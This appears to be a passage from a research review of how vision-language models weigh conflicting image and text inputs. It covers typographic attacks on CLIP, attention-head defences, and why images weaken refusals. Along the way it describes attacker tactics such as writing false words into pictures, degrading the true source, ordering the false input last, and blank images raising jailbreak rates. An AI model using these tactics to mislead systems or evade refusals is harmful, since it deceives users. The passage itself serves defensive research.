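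Suppose the misleading question gives the wrong object a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.2. Then $\mathcal{L} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If replacing one head's output brings both probabilities to 0.4, $\mathcal{L}$ falls to 0 and the head's score is 1.10. The original output was pushing the model towards the premise, so this is a driving head. A head with a negative score is a resisting head, because replacing its output pushes the model further towards the premise.

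When scores were averaged over 256 examples, all five models had both driving and resisting heads, mostly in the middle and deep layers. The driving scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting scores. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of the total resisting effect, against 14.0% of the driving effect for the top five driving heads. The 1.51 ratio adds up effects measured one head at a time. Heads can duplicate or offset one another, so the ratio doesn't show how much stronger the driving effect is when all the heads act together.

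The researchers therefore switched heads off while the models answered 500 new questions. All five models followed the false premise less often without the driving heads and more often without the resisting heads. Switching off random heads changed little. When the researchers switched off 30 heads of each type together, the rate of following the premise often returned to roughly its normal level or rose above it. That makes sense if 30 heads account for a larger share of the resistance than of the drive.

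The driving heads respond to more than missing objects. The researchers chose them using false premises about objects, but switching them off also cut LLaVA-NeXT's error rate on attributes from 65% to 33%.

Switching these heads off permanently could damage ordinary answers, so Jiang and colleagues built a conditional correction called MACI (Modality-conflict-Aware Causal Intervention). A probe uses the average output of 40 resisting heads at the last token to estimate whether the question conflicts with the picture. If the estimate passes a threshold, MACI sets the outputs of 30 to 64 driving heads to zero; otherwise it changes nothing. The probe scored 0.89 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

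| Model | False premises followed, normal | Driving heads off | With MACI | Accuracy on neutral questions, normal / MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% / 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% / 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% / 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% / 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% / 56.9% |

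MACI reduced errors more than the four existing correction methods the researchers tried. Accuracy fell only slightly for three models, but InternVL3 lost 4.7 points and LLaVA-7B lost 6.5. Since MACI does nothing unless the probe fires, these losses must come from false alarms on questions where the driving heads were helping the model answer correctly. Even with MACI, the best model still followed about a quarter of the false premises.

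### False captions

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired each picture with a randomly chosen wrong caption and asked models either what the picture showed or what the caption said, so each question had a right answer. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the picture even when asked about the caption. Whether Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate about the picture or the caption depended on the set of pictures. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, its accuracy was 91.7% for the picture and 86.0% for the caption. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, it was 31.4% for the picture and 98.4% for the caption.

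Probes recovered both the pictured object and the captioned one from the models' hidden states, and in the last layers they detected almost perfectly whether the two matched. But the answer tended to follow whichever source shaped the hidden states more. The researchers clustered the last-layer states and found that accuracy was higher the more closely the clusters matched the requested source rather than the other one (correlation 0.94).

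Hua and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. One head in layer 11, which they call a router head, mostly favoured whichever source the question was about. Amplifying it raised accuracy about CIFAR-100 pictures from 31.4% to 40.6%, and about Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 92.3%. Other heads favoured one source regardless of the question. Amplifying an "image promotion head" in layer 19 improved answers about pictures but cut accuracy about Pascal VOC captions by 31 points. Amplifying a "caption promotion head" in layer 13 had the opposite effect. Because tenfold amplification takes a head far outside its normal range, these results show what the heads can do, but not how much they contribute in ordinary use.

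The poor results on tiny pictures may come from weak visual evidence. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, tested the effect of weaker evidence by blurring pictures for Qwen3-VL-8B. With the picture alone, accuracy fell from 85% to 65% under the strongest blur. When a contradicting text was present, the share of answers that followed the picture fell from 47% to 3%, even though the model could still answer most questions from the blurred picture alone.

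The order of the sources matters too. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models two passages that contradicted each other, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of the text. If $I$ and $T$ are the shares of answers that consistently follow the picture and the text, their measure of preference is

$$G = 100 \cdot \frac{I - T}{I + T}$$

A positive score means a model follows the picture more often than the text. One that follows the picture 30% of the time and the text 10% of the time scores +50. On one set of questions, Qwen3-Omni scored −38 when the picture came first and +79 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever came last. Eight of the 13 models changed which source they favoured when the order was reversed on that set, and six did on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in either order, strongly on one set and only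 slightly on the other. Asking GPT-5.4 to consider both sources made it less balanced, moving its score from +2 to +71 when the picture came first.

### Pictures against learned knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". They kept only cases in which the model gave the conventional ending, here "moon", without the picture. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the conventional ending only 27% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B 24%. It would be unfair to call following the picture an error, since a sentence about a picture should probably describe it.

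The researchers used the logit lens and found that attention layers tended to favour the picture, while feed-forward layers tended to favour learned knowledge. They then picked the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured learned knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first group gave about 60% of its attention to image tokens, compared with 28% for the second. Reducing the first group's attention to the picture and increasing the second group's attention to the text raised the share of conventional endings to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma. Doing the same to 100 random heads had little effect.

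Ortu and colleagues suggest that information from the picture reaches the last token directly in the late layers. Erasing the patches that the picture-favouring heads attended to restored many conventional endings, but it also removed those patches from the indirect route through the text, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two routes.

In a stricter test, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, gave five models pictures of recoloured objects and asked explicitly what colour the objects usually are. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time with normal pictures but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones, because they often named the colour in the picture.

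Patching identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads as influential. Switching off the main group of these changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on knowledge, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a few specific heads to override it. However, they found these heads by comparing the prompt "What color is a strawberry usually?" with one about the strawberry "here", so some heads may simply respond to the word "usually". The picture still had an advantage, but a smaller one, when the researchers instead chose heads by comparing two pictures under the same prompt. Switching off those heads changed up to 40.6% of the picture-based answers.

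A picture can also make a model more likely to answer from what it learned in training when the prompt's text contradicts it. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), the prompt stated a false fact and then asked about it. For example, it gave the wrong artist for a painting, then asked who painted it, either naming the painting or showing it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the artist it had learned in training 4% of the time when the painting was named and 52% of the time when it was shown. The effect varied widely between models and questions, and was almost absent in Gemma-3-27B.

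Timing explains the difference. When a painting is named in text, the name's tokens attend to the false statement early, which weakens the feed-forward layers that would otherwise retrieve the learned fact. When the researchers blocked that attention, the models moved back towards the learned fact. Restoring the feed-forward layers' original outputs largely cancelled this shift. When the painting is shown as an image, the model needs more layers to recognise it, so the false statement has less effect on retrieval. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that image states come to resemble text states only slowly.

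The claim that models follow the picture over their learned knowledge therefore applies best to visible properties, such as colour. When a model recognises something in a picture and recalls facts about it, the picture may make the model more likely to rely on what it has learned. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which tested edited facts, also found that most models leaned towards what they had learned.

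### Steering towards a chosen source

Pan and colleagues looked for attention heads that could push the answer towards either the picture or the text. For each conflicting pair, they also ran the model on the picture alone and on the text alone, then patched the output of one head at a time from these runs into the conflicting run. A head scored highly only if its picture-only output moved the answer towards the picture and its text-only output moved it towards the text. Ten examples were enough to choose 30 "arbitration heads" from more than a thousand.

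To steer the model towards a trusted source, they change the attention scores of these heads before softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} + \alpha\, c\, s_j, \qquad s_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the trusted source} \\ -1 & \text{if it belongs to the other source} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$, between 0 and 1, is the head's relative influence, and $\alpha$ is 30. For a head with $c$ close to 1, this multiplies the weight of trusted tokens relative to the others by about $e^{60}$, or $10^{26}$. Such a head in effect stops attending to the other source, although heads outside the chosen group can still attend to both.

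On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-VL towards the picture raised the share of answers that followed the picture from 47% to 80%, and steering it towards the text raised the text's share from 42% to 87%. Steering 30 random heads towards the picture made almost no difference. Telling the model in the prompt to follow the picture gave the picture a 61% share, and telling it to follow the text gave the text 65%.

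Deleting a text known to be false works even better than steering, since Qwen3-VL scored 85% with the picture alone. Steering is more useful when conflicts are rare and the text usually helps, as accuracy was 94.5% when the text agreed with the picture. Pan and colleagues therefore built an adaptive version that compares the model's predictions from each source alone and steers harder when those predictions disagree. It keeps most of the benefit of having both sources, but someone still has to specify which one to trust.

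### Modality sabotage

In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term "modality sabotage" for a confident error from one channel that overrides the evidence from the rest. They studied it in emotion recognition. A language model judged the emotion in each video clip from the transcript, from a description of the voice, from a description of the visible scene, and from all three together. For each judgment, the model gave confidence scores to possible emotions, and a program added up the scores.

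Suppose the transcript and the visible scene each give "happy" a score of 45, and the voice gives "angry" 95. If the scores are added without the combined judgment, "angry" comes out ahead by 95 to 90, although two of the three channels were right. The researchers call it potential sabotage when a channel is wrong with at least 70% confidence, and successful sabotage when the final answer repeats that error. Successful sabotage doesn't prove that the channel caused the mistake, because other channels may have made the same one.

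Across three datasets, the voice was the main source of wrong answers, while the transcript contributed most to correct ones. When the first choice was wrong, the correct emotion often ranked second. On one dataset, GPT-5-nano's combined scores ranked the correct emotion first in 33% of clips and in the top two in 62%. Asking the model to rate the quality of each input and weighting the scores by those ratings didn't make the first choice more accurate overall.

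The study gives a clear definition of such cases and a way to count them. It shows little about how channels mix inside a model, because every channel reached the language model as a written description and the addition took place outside the model.

### What an attacker gains from a conflict

Someone who controls only one channel can sometimes override correct information from elsewhere. For example, a false claim in the question can outweigh a genuine photograph, or a doctored photograph can outweigh what the model learned in training. In Pan and colleagues' test, blurring the picture gave the contradicting text more influence, even though the text stayed the same. An attacker could therefore weaken the true source instead of making the false one more convincing. Placing the false source last may also help with models that favour the latest input.

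A fixed rule about which source to trust would leave a model vulnerable whenever that source was wrong. A model that always favoured the picture would reject more false premises, but anyone able to alter the picture could mislead it, for instance by writing false words in it. MACI has this problem because it treats the picture as true. If someone had forged the picture and the text was correct, the conflict could trigger the probe, and the correction would push the model further towards the forgery. Nobody has tested this case, and Jiang and colleagues leave misleading pictures to future work. A model that always favoured the text would accept false premises even when the picture contradicted them. One that always favoured its learned knowledge would describe a blue strawberry as red and ignore documents newer than its training.

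Whether a model should trust the image or the text depends on who could have tampered with each, and this is often impossible to tell from the image and text alone. A hospital can decide to trust a scan over the notes attached to it, but an assistant that reads web pages often gets both the image and the text from the same unknown person, so their source gives it no reason to prefer either.

Probing results from Hua and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues suggest that detecting a conflict is easier than resolving it. A system could therefore report the mismatch and ask the user, instead of choosing between the image and the text itself. This would help only against attacks that create a contradiction. It would not catch a harmful request split between a photograph and a question that are each harmless alone, or an attacker who puts the same false claim in both the image and the text.

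These experiments mostly concern factual errors, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. Lee and colleagues did test harmful requests and found that putting the whole instruction into a picture raised attack success by about 7 percentage points on average across three open models. But the request meant the same whether it was given as text or as a picture, so the test involved no conflict, and the increase may have a different cause.

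## Words written inside pictures and the components that read them

An attacker can write a false word inside the picture, next to the evidence it contradicts, instead of adding a false caption to the prompt. Researchers understand the internal path of this typographic attack better than that of any other attack, at least in CLIP, LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. They traced it to a small set of attention heads and weakened the attack by switching those heads off.

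*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) described an attack in which writing added to a picture makes CLIP mislabel it. CLIP names an object by comparing the picture with a list of written labels and choosing the closest. The Decoder reported that when an apple had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it, CLIP labelled it an iPod. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, gave the example of a single neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so dollar signs could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. The attack needed only pen and paper. CLIP learned to read without anyone setting out to teach it, probably because words visible in a picture often appear in the caption too.

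### How much a written word changes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. A second version of each photograph, with the word covered up, served as a comparison. The model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table also includes some vision-language models, which got the same two options in a written question.

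| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (LLaVA's encoder) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

When tested alone, LLaVA's encoder chose the written word in two-thirds of the pictures. All three LLaVA models use this encoder, yet the largest got 85% right, so the image tokens must still have contained information about the object. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes the attack less effective, although the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. Accuracy also varied with training data. One CLIP architecture scored from 68% to 92% with the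 word visible, depending on which of ten collections of images and captions it was trained on.

They also replaced the handwriting with the same word in a digital font. For the CLIP-type models, the handwritten and digital words had the same outcome in about 85% of pictures on average. This matters because most work on the mechanism uses digitally added words.

A wrong label can make a robot take the wrong action. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that had to fetch an object and put it somewhere else. They put one sticker with the object's name where the robot would usually see it first. The robot took the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs (68%). In 37 of these it picked up the sticker, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of the sticker. The robot's software stores each label in a three-dimensional map and doesn't check it again,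 so the robot sometimes returned for the sticker after losing sight of it.

The 59 runs were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot, with no sticker present, completed the task or failed only at the final placement. More importantly, Iranmanesh and Liu say the robot's original object detector isn't susceptible to written words, so they added a CLIP component that could overrule it. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a robot relies on CLIP, but it doesn't measure how many robots rely on it.

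### Where CLIP reads

The version of CLIP in these studies adds an extra token, called the class token, to the image patches. CLIP uses this token's final state as its summary of the picture and compares only that summary with the labels. A written word can therefore change which label CLIP chooses only if information about the word reaches the class token.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the layers where this happens. The researchers took photographs from 100 classes of the standard ImageNet collection and printed the name of a wrong class on each. At every layer, they trained two probes on the class token, one to identify the object and the other the word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the model and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer. Both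 probes tended to improve after attention and get worse after the feed-forward networks, so the researchers searched for the source among the attention heads.

They scored each head by how much of its attention to the picture goes to areas with writing. If $A^*_{t}(x)$ is the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$ in head $i$ of layer $\ell$, the score is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{writing}} A^*_{t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A^*_{t}(x)}$$

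Suppose the class token gives 0.40 of its attention to itself, 0.45 to patches with writing and 0.15 to the other patches. Patches receive 0.60 of the attention in total, so this picture adds 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 to the head's score. Over 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom, a few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the model. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers with these heads.

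The words were always in the same place, so a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would score high even if it ignored writing. Hufe and colleagues therefore use the score only to decide which heads to test first.

### Switching the reading heads off

Their algorithm, Dyslexify, builds up a set of heads to switch off:

1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Take the next head and set what it adds to the class token to zero, leaving the patches alone.
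3. If accuracy on pictures with added words doesn't improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy does improve, keep the head switched off, provided that accuracy on ordinary pictures stays less than one percentage point below the original model's. Otherwise stop.

This switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in each of five CLIP models of different sizes, including 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with added words rose by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points, while accuracy on the ordinary pictures never fell by more than 0.7 points. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three other sets of attack pictures that were not used to choose the heads.

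The repair only partly restores accuracy. In the model with the largest gain on ImageNet-100, accuracy on images with added words rose from 46.7% to 68.8%, but accuracy without the words was 82.6%, so the words still lowered it by about 14 points. Either other heads also carry information about the word, or switching off more heads would have damaged ordinary recognition too much.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that these heads cause the errors. Hufe and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring head in the smallest model attends more to the patches when a picture contains writing, and otherwise leaves more of the attention on the class token itself. Some ordinary photographs also drew its attention to the patches, and on inspection these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. The researchers then controlled this balance directly in all the selected heads. They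 set the class token's attention to itself to $\alpha$ and shared out the rest in the original proportions:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\,\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^*}{\sum_t A^*_t}\,\right]$$

In the example above, raising $\alpha$ from 0.40 to 0.80 cuts the attention to the writing from 0.45 to 0.15. Raising $\alpha$ made the models less likely to choose the written word, and lowering it made them more likely to. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the main text and the formula agree.) An ablation can weaken a behaviour simply by damaging the model, but damage is a harder explanation to defend here because adjusting the same few heads both weakened and strengthened the attack.

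### Finding the heads with fewer labels

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures because it measures accuracy after each step. It also ranks heads by where they attend, but a head can attend to a word and copy something else from those patches, such as the colour of the paper. One research group published two methods in 2026 that address both problems.

The July method, which Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, examines what each head copies. It draws many random directions in the space of the head's output and treats each as a possible concept. Let $V_j$ be how strongly patch $j$ points in that direction, $A_j$ the attention the patch receives, and $F = \sum_k A_k V_k$ the head's total output in that direction. A small increase in the attention score $s_j$, before softmax, then changes the total by

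$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A patch gets a high value only if the head already attends to it and it has more of the concept than the head's weighted average. With $A_j = 0.3$, $V_j = 2$ and $F = 1$, the value is 0.3. The method averages the positive values over the patches with writing, $m_{\text{text}}$, and over all the others, $m_{\text{other}}$, and combines them into a text score:

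$$\text{text score} = \frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{other}}}$$

Heads well above the average of their layer count as reading heads. The method searches only the last fifth of the layers. In the chosen heads, it moves all of the class token's attention away from the patches, equivalent to $\alpha = 1$. It requires the location of the added words, but no information about what the pictures show. Choosing the heads took 1,280 pictures and less than a minute per model. Hufe and colleagues' search took over an hour on their smallest model, although they say a much smaller set of pictures gives nearly the same heads.

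The November method can do without added words as well. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, train a sparse dictionary for each head, much like the transcoders that Yang and colleagues used, and look at the pictures that activate each feature most. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that resemble one another. A feature for lettering responds to camera lenses, book covers and shop signs, which have little in common apart from the writing. The "clarity score" of a feature is the average similarity between the $N$ pictures that activate it, where $e_i$ is CLIP's summary of picture $i$:

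$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Heads whose features have unusually low clarity count as reading heads. The same paper also tests a version of the July text score that uses the learned features instead of random directions. The table shows average accuracy across five CLIP models.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 (1,000 attack pictures) | ImageNet-100 with realistic signs and labels |
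|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify, as published | 81.0% | 68.5% | not tested |
| Dyslexify, rerun for the July paper | 81.3% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| November method, clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| November method, text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| November method, clarity score with gating | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

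Both newer methods do somewhat better than Dyslexify, but the November method doesn't improve on the July one in these tests, and the November paper doesn't compare the two. On a small set of sticky-note pictures, the clarity score raised one model from 39% to 86%. The two papers start from different baselines on that set, so the results there don't show which method is better. The November paper reports that ranking heads directly by their attributions, without a dictionary, works about as well for defence. The dictionary is mainly useful for choosing heads without any added words.

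Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads serves as a control. Twenty random draws per model changed accuracy on attacked pictures by −5 to +8 points on average, and did far more damage to ordinary recognition than switching off the low-clarity heads. Switching off the low-clarity heads also worked better than the best random draw in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

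In further tests, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so these heads seem to detect the look of writing, whether or not it is legible. In the smallest model, a blank border also gave a similar ranking, so some of its "reading" heads may simply attend to the edges of a picture. The clarity score became much less reliable when the researchers added the same few words to all the pictures used for scoring, because CLIP rated pictures with the same word as similar. The score relies on CLIP's similarity ratings, which the attack exploits.

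### The cost of not reading

Removing a model's ability to read protects it from misleading text in images but also stops it from reading useful text, such as street signs. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss by having CLIP match pictures of single words to the correct word. Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points. With a short list of candidates, the smallest model fell from 56% to 25% and the largest from 75% to 54%. The larger models could still read many words, which is consistent with the attack still sometimes working on them.

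For some uses, losing the ability to read hardly matters. In a skin-lesion model built on CLIP, added words cut accuracy on one melanoma test from 84% to 62%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81%. A doctor doesn't need that model to read. Reading can matter elsewhere in medicine, though, because X-rays often carry an "R" that marks the patient's right side. Models that process invoices, screenshots or web pages need to read to do their job.

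The November method tries to reduce the side effects by gating. It measures how large a head's contribution $\varphi$ normally is on pictures without text, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and switches the head off only when

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

Gating helps on ordinary pictures. In the largest model, it cut the loss of accuracy from 3.3 points to 0.4. But choosing the threshold $\theta$ required attacked pictures with known answers, so this version needs labels. It is also unlikely to preserve the model's ability to read, because it switches the heads off when they are unusually active, which is when there is something to read. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on reading to future work.

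Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which uses a standard text detector to find the writing in each picture and then blurs it. On ImageNet-100 pictures with added words, blurring gave 2 to 11 points higher accuracy than Dyslexify in all five models, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no computation afterwards. For someone who only wants the best protection for a CLIP classifier, blurring is still probably the better starting point, so knowing which heads read text has so far been more useful for explaining the attack than for stopping it.

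A system could apply either defence only to tasks that don't need reading. A shop's system, for example, could use the repaired encoder to recognise a product and the original one to read its price. This requires deciding in advance which encoder each task needs, and many questions need both. To say whether a jar's label matches its contents, a model has to read the label but identify the contents independently of it.

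None of these defences has been tested against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because an attacker can't optimise written words with gradients. But an attacker could try different kinds of writing and keep what works. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that switching off the heads they target might not stop writing that looks unlike ordinary script.

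### Repairing the encoder of a vision-language model

CLIP's image output passes through its class token, and Dyslexify protects only that token. LLaVA-type models pass the patch tokens to the language model, and those still contain the writing. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that Dyslexify may therefore be less effective in these models.

In vision-language models, both newer methods set the entire output of the chosen heads to zero, including their output for the patches. The tests used RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading writing. The July paper tested seven models at three levels of difficulty. The largest gain was 2.4 points, for Gemma-3-12B on the easiest level, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.3%. The same model scored 94.6% on pictures without misleading writing, so the repair recovered only about a twentieth of the loss. The paper's abstract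 calls the gains "substantial", which fits its results for CLIP classifiers much better than these.

It is also doubtful that the chosen heads were special in Gemma. In the November paper, switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers worked just as well on the easy and medium questions. On the hard ones, the model scored 46.9% with the chosen heads off, 46.0% with the random ones off and 46.7% with none off. This comparison used only one random draw. Qwen3-VL-8B's gains of about two points were too consistent to be chance, but InternVL3.5-8B showed no change. InternVL's selection was also unstable, since two training runs of the dictionary produced largely different sets of heads in the deepest layer involved.

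These encoders may use many more heads to read text, especially since developers want such models to read documents. Hundreds of patch tokens can also carry information about a written word into the language model, whereas CLIP has only one token to protect. Neither paper separates these explanations. Researchers could do so by blocking the language model's attention to the patches that contain writing and comparing the result with switching off heads in the encoder.

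In the sticky-note test, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 58% to 85% with the largest language model, even though the encoder, and so its ability to read, stayed the same. This suggests that a model that reads the word and recognises that it doesn't answer the question is a better goal than a model that can't read. Hua and colleagues' router head, which favours whichever source the question is about, shows that a language model can have components for this kind of choice. However, they tested it with captions in the prompt, and nobody has shown that it also separates an object from a word in the same picture.

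Tests that score how a model names objects are also weak evidence about attacks that use written instructions that agents obey, or harmful requests shown as pictures of text. In those attacks the model reads the text correctly, and the harm comes from what it does next.

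## Comparing the same harmful request with and without an image

When a model complies with a harmful request that comes with an image, the cause may be what the image shows, how the request is worded, or the mere presence of an image. To separate these causes, researchers give a model the same request with and without an image. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding a blank image to openly harmful text raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests.

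Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested the same model with several kinds of image. They used VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless photographs that aren't needed to answer them. They also used 330 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a related photograph. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged unsafe.

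| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91% | 12.73% |
| Request and a written caption of the photograph | 5.52% | 4.85% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.87% | 23.94% |
| Request and the photograph with added noise | 57.21% | 25.76% |
| Request and the photograph | 61.53% | 21.52% |

On VLSafe, the blank image accounts for 55 of the 60 points that the photograph added. The comparison between rows is more reliable than the percentages. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that two common ways of scoring answers, keyword matching and a judge model, agreed hardly more often than chance.

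Researchers have proposed three explanations. The image may move the model's hidden states out of the region where it learned to refuse, it may keep the model from recognising the harm, or the model may recognise the harm and still not refuse.

### The modality gap

Liu and colleagues proposed the first of these. They attribute the modality gap to training the image encoder and the language model separately, with the language model learning to refuse from text alone. To test this, they plotted the last token's hidden state in the top layer along the two directions in which the states varied most. Requests with an image formed a separate group from requests without one, even if the image was blank or noisy.

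This shows that the model registers the presence of an image, which would also be true of a model that refused every harmful request. To link the gap to refusals, researchers need to measure both in the same models. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, did this with the modality integration rate (MIR):

$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^{v}),\ \omega(\alpha_k f_k^{t})\big)$$

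Here $f_k^{v}$ and $f_k^{t}$ are the vectors of the image tokens and the text tokens at layer $k$. The factor $\alpha_k$ scales them so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet distance, compares both the averages and the spreads of the two groups. If each vector were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the image tokens have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the text tokens have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If the only other layer has a distance of 2, the MIR is ln(5 + 2), or about 1.95. Despite the name, a higher "integration rate" means a larger gap between the image and text tokens.

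Yang and colleagues compared this measure with the share of unsafe answers on HADES, where each request came with a matching picture from the web. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap in the finished models and 0.78 for the gap after pretraining, the earlier stage in which developers train only the projector. The gaps at the two stages had a correlation of 0.93, so the gap seems to arise in pretraining and persist.

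These numbers come from very few models. The paper mentions five but names four, two of which are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the two measures were unrelated, four models would still produce a correlation of at least 0.71 in either direction about 29% of the time, and five models about 18% of the time. For 0.78, the figures are 22% and 12%. Yang and colleagues have better evidence from pretraining, where unsafe answers became less common when they penalised the distance between image and text vectors.

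The explanation is also incomplete. MIR compares image tokens with text tokens, but the model starts its answer from the last token, which is a text token. In the blank-image test, the harmful words are also text tokens, and they enter the model exactly as they would without an image. Their distance from the image tokens doesn't by itself explain why the model stops refusing. The image must also change how the model processes those words at the last token.

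### Failing to perceive the harm

Another explanation is that the change makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B with requests whose meaning depended on a picture. For the text-only version, they replaced the picture with a caption. They trained probes to tell safe from unsafe requests using the last token's hidden state.

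In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time on the text versions but only about 65% of the time on the picture versions, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on text and tested on pictures classified about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but it also classified about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

Zou and colleagues also measured the direction of the change. They subtracted the average state for unsafe text requests from the average for safe ones to get a vector pointing towards "safe", then compared it with the shift that occurred when a picture replaced the caption. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.7 for requests the model complied with and below 0.2 for requests it refused. Adding a blank image to a harmful request also moved the states somewhat towards "safe".

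The captions may have made the text versions too easy. A model was given the request when it wrote each caption, so the caption could name the thing in the picture that made the request harmful. On the picture versions, the probe depended on what the probed model had recognised in the image. Some of the difference between 90% and 65% may reflect weak image recognition in two old models.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used photographs from VLGuard, each paired with both a harmful and a harmless instruction, so the photograph alone couldn't be used to tell which was which. When LLaVA models received only the instructions, harmful and harmless ones formed separate groups, much as in the original language models. Adding the photographs largely removed this separation. The separation with text alone is good evidence that training on pictures hadn't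 erased what the language model had learned about harmful text.

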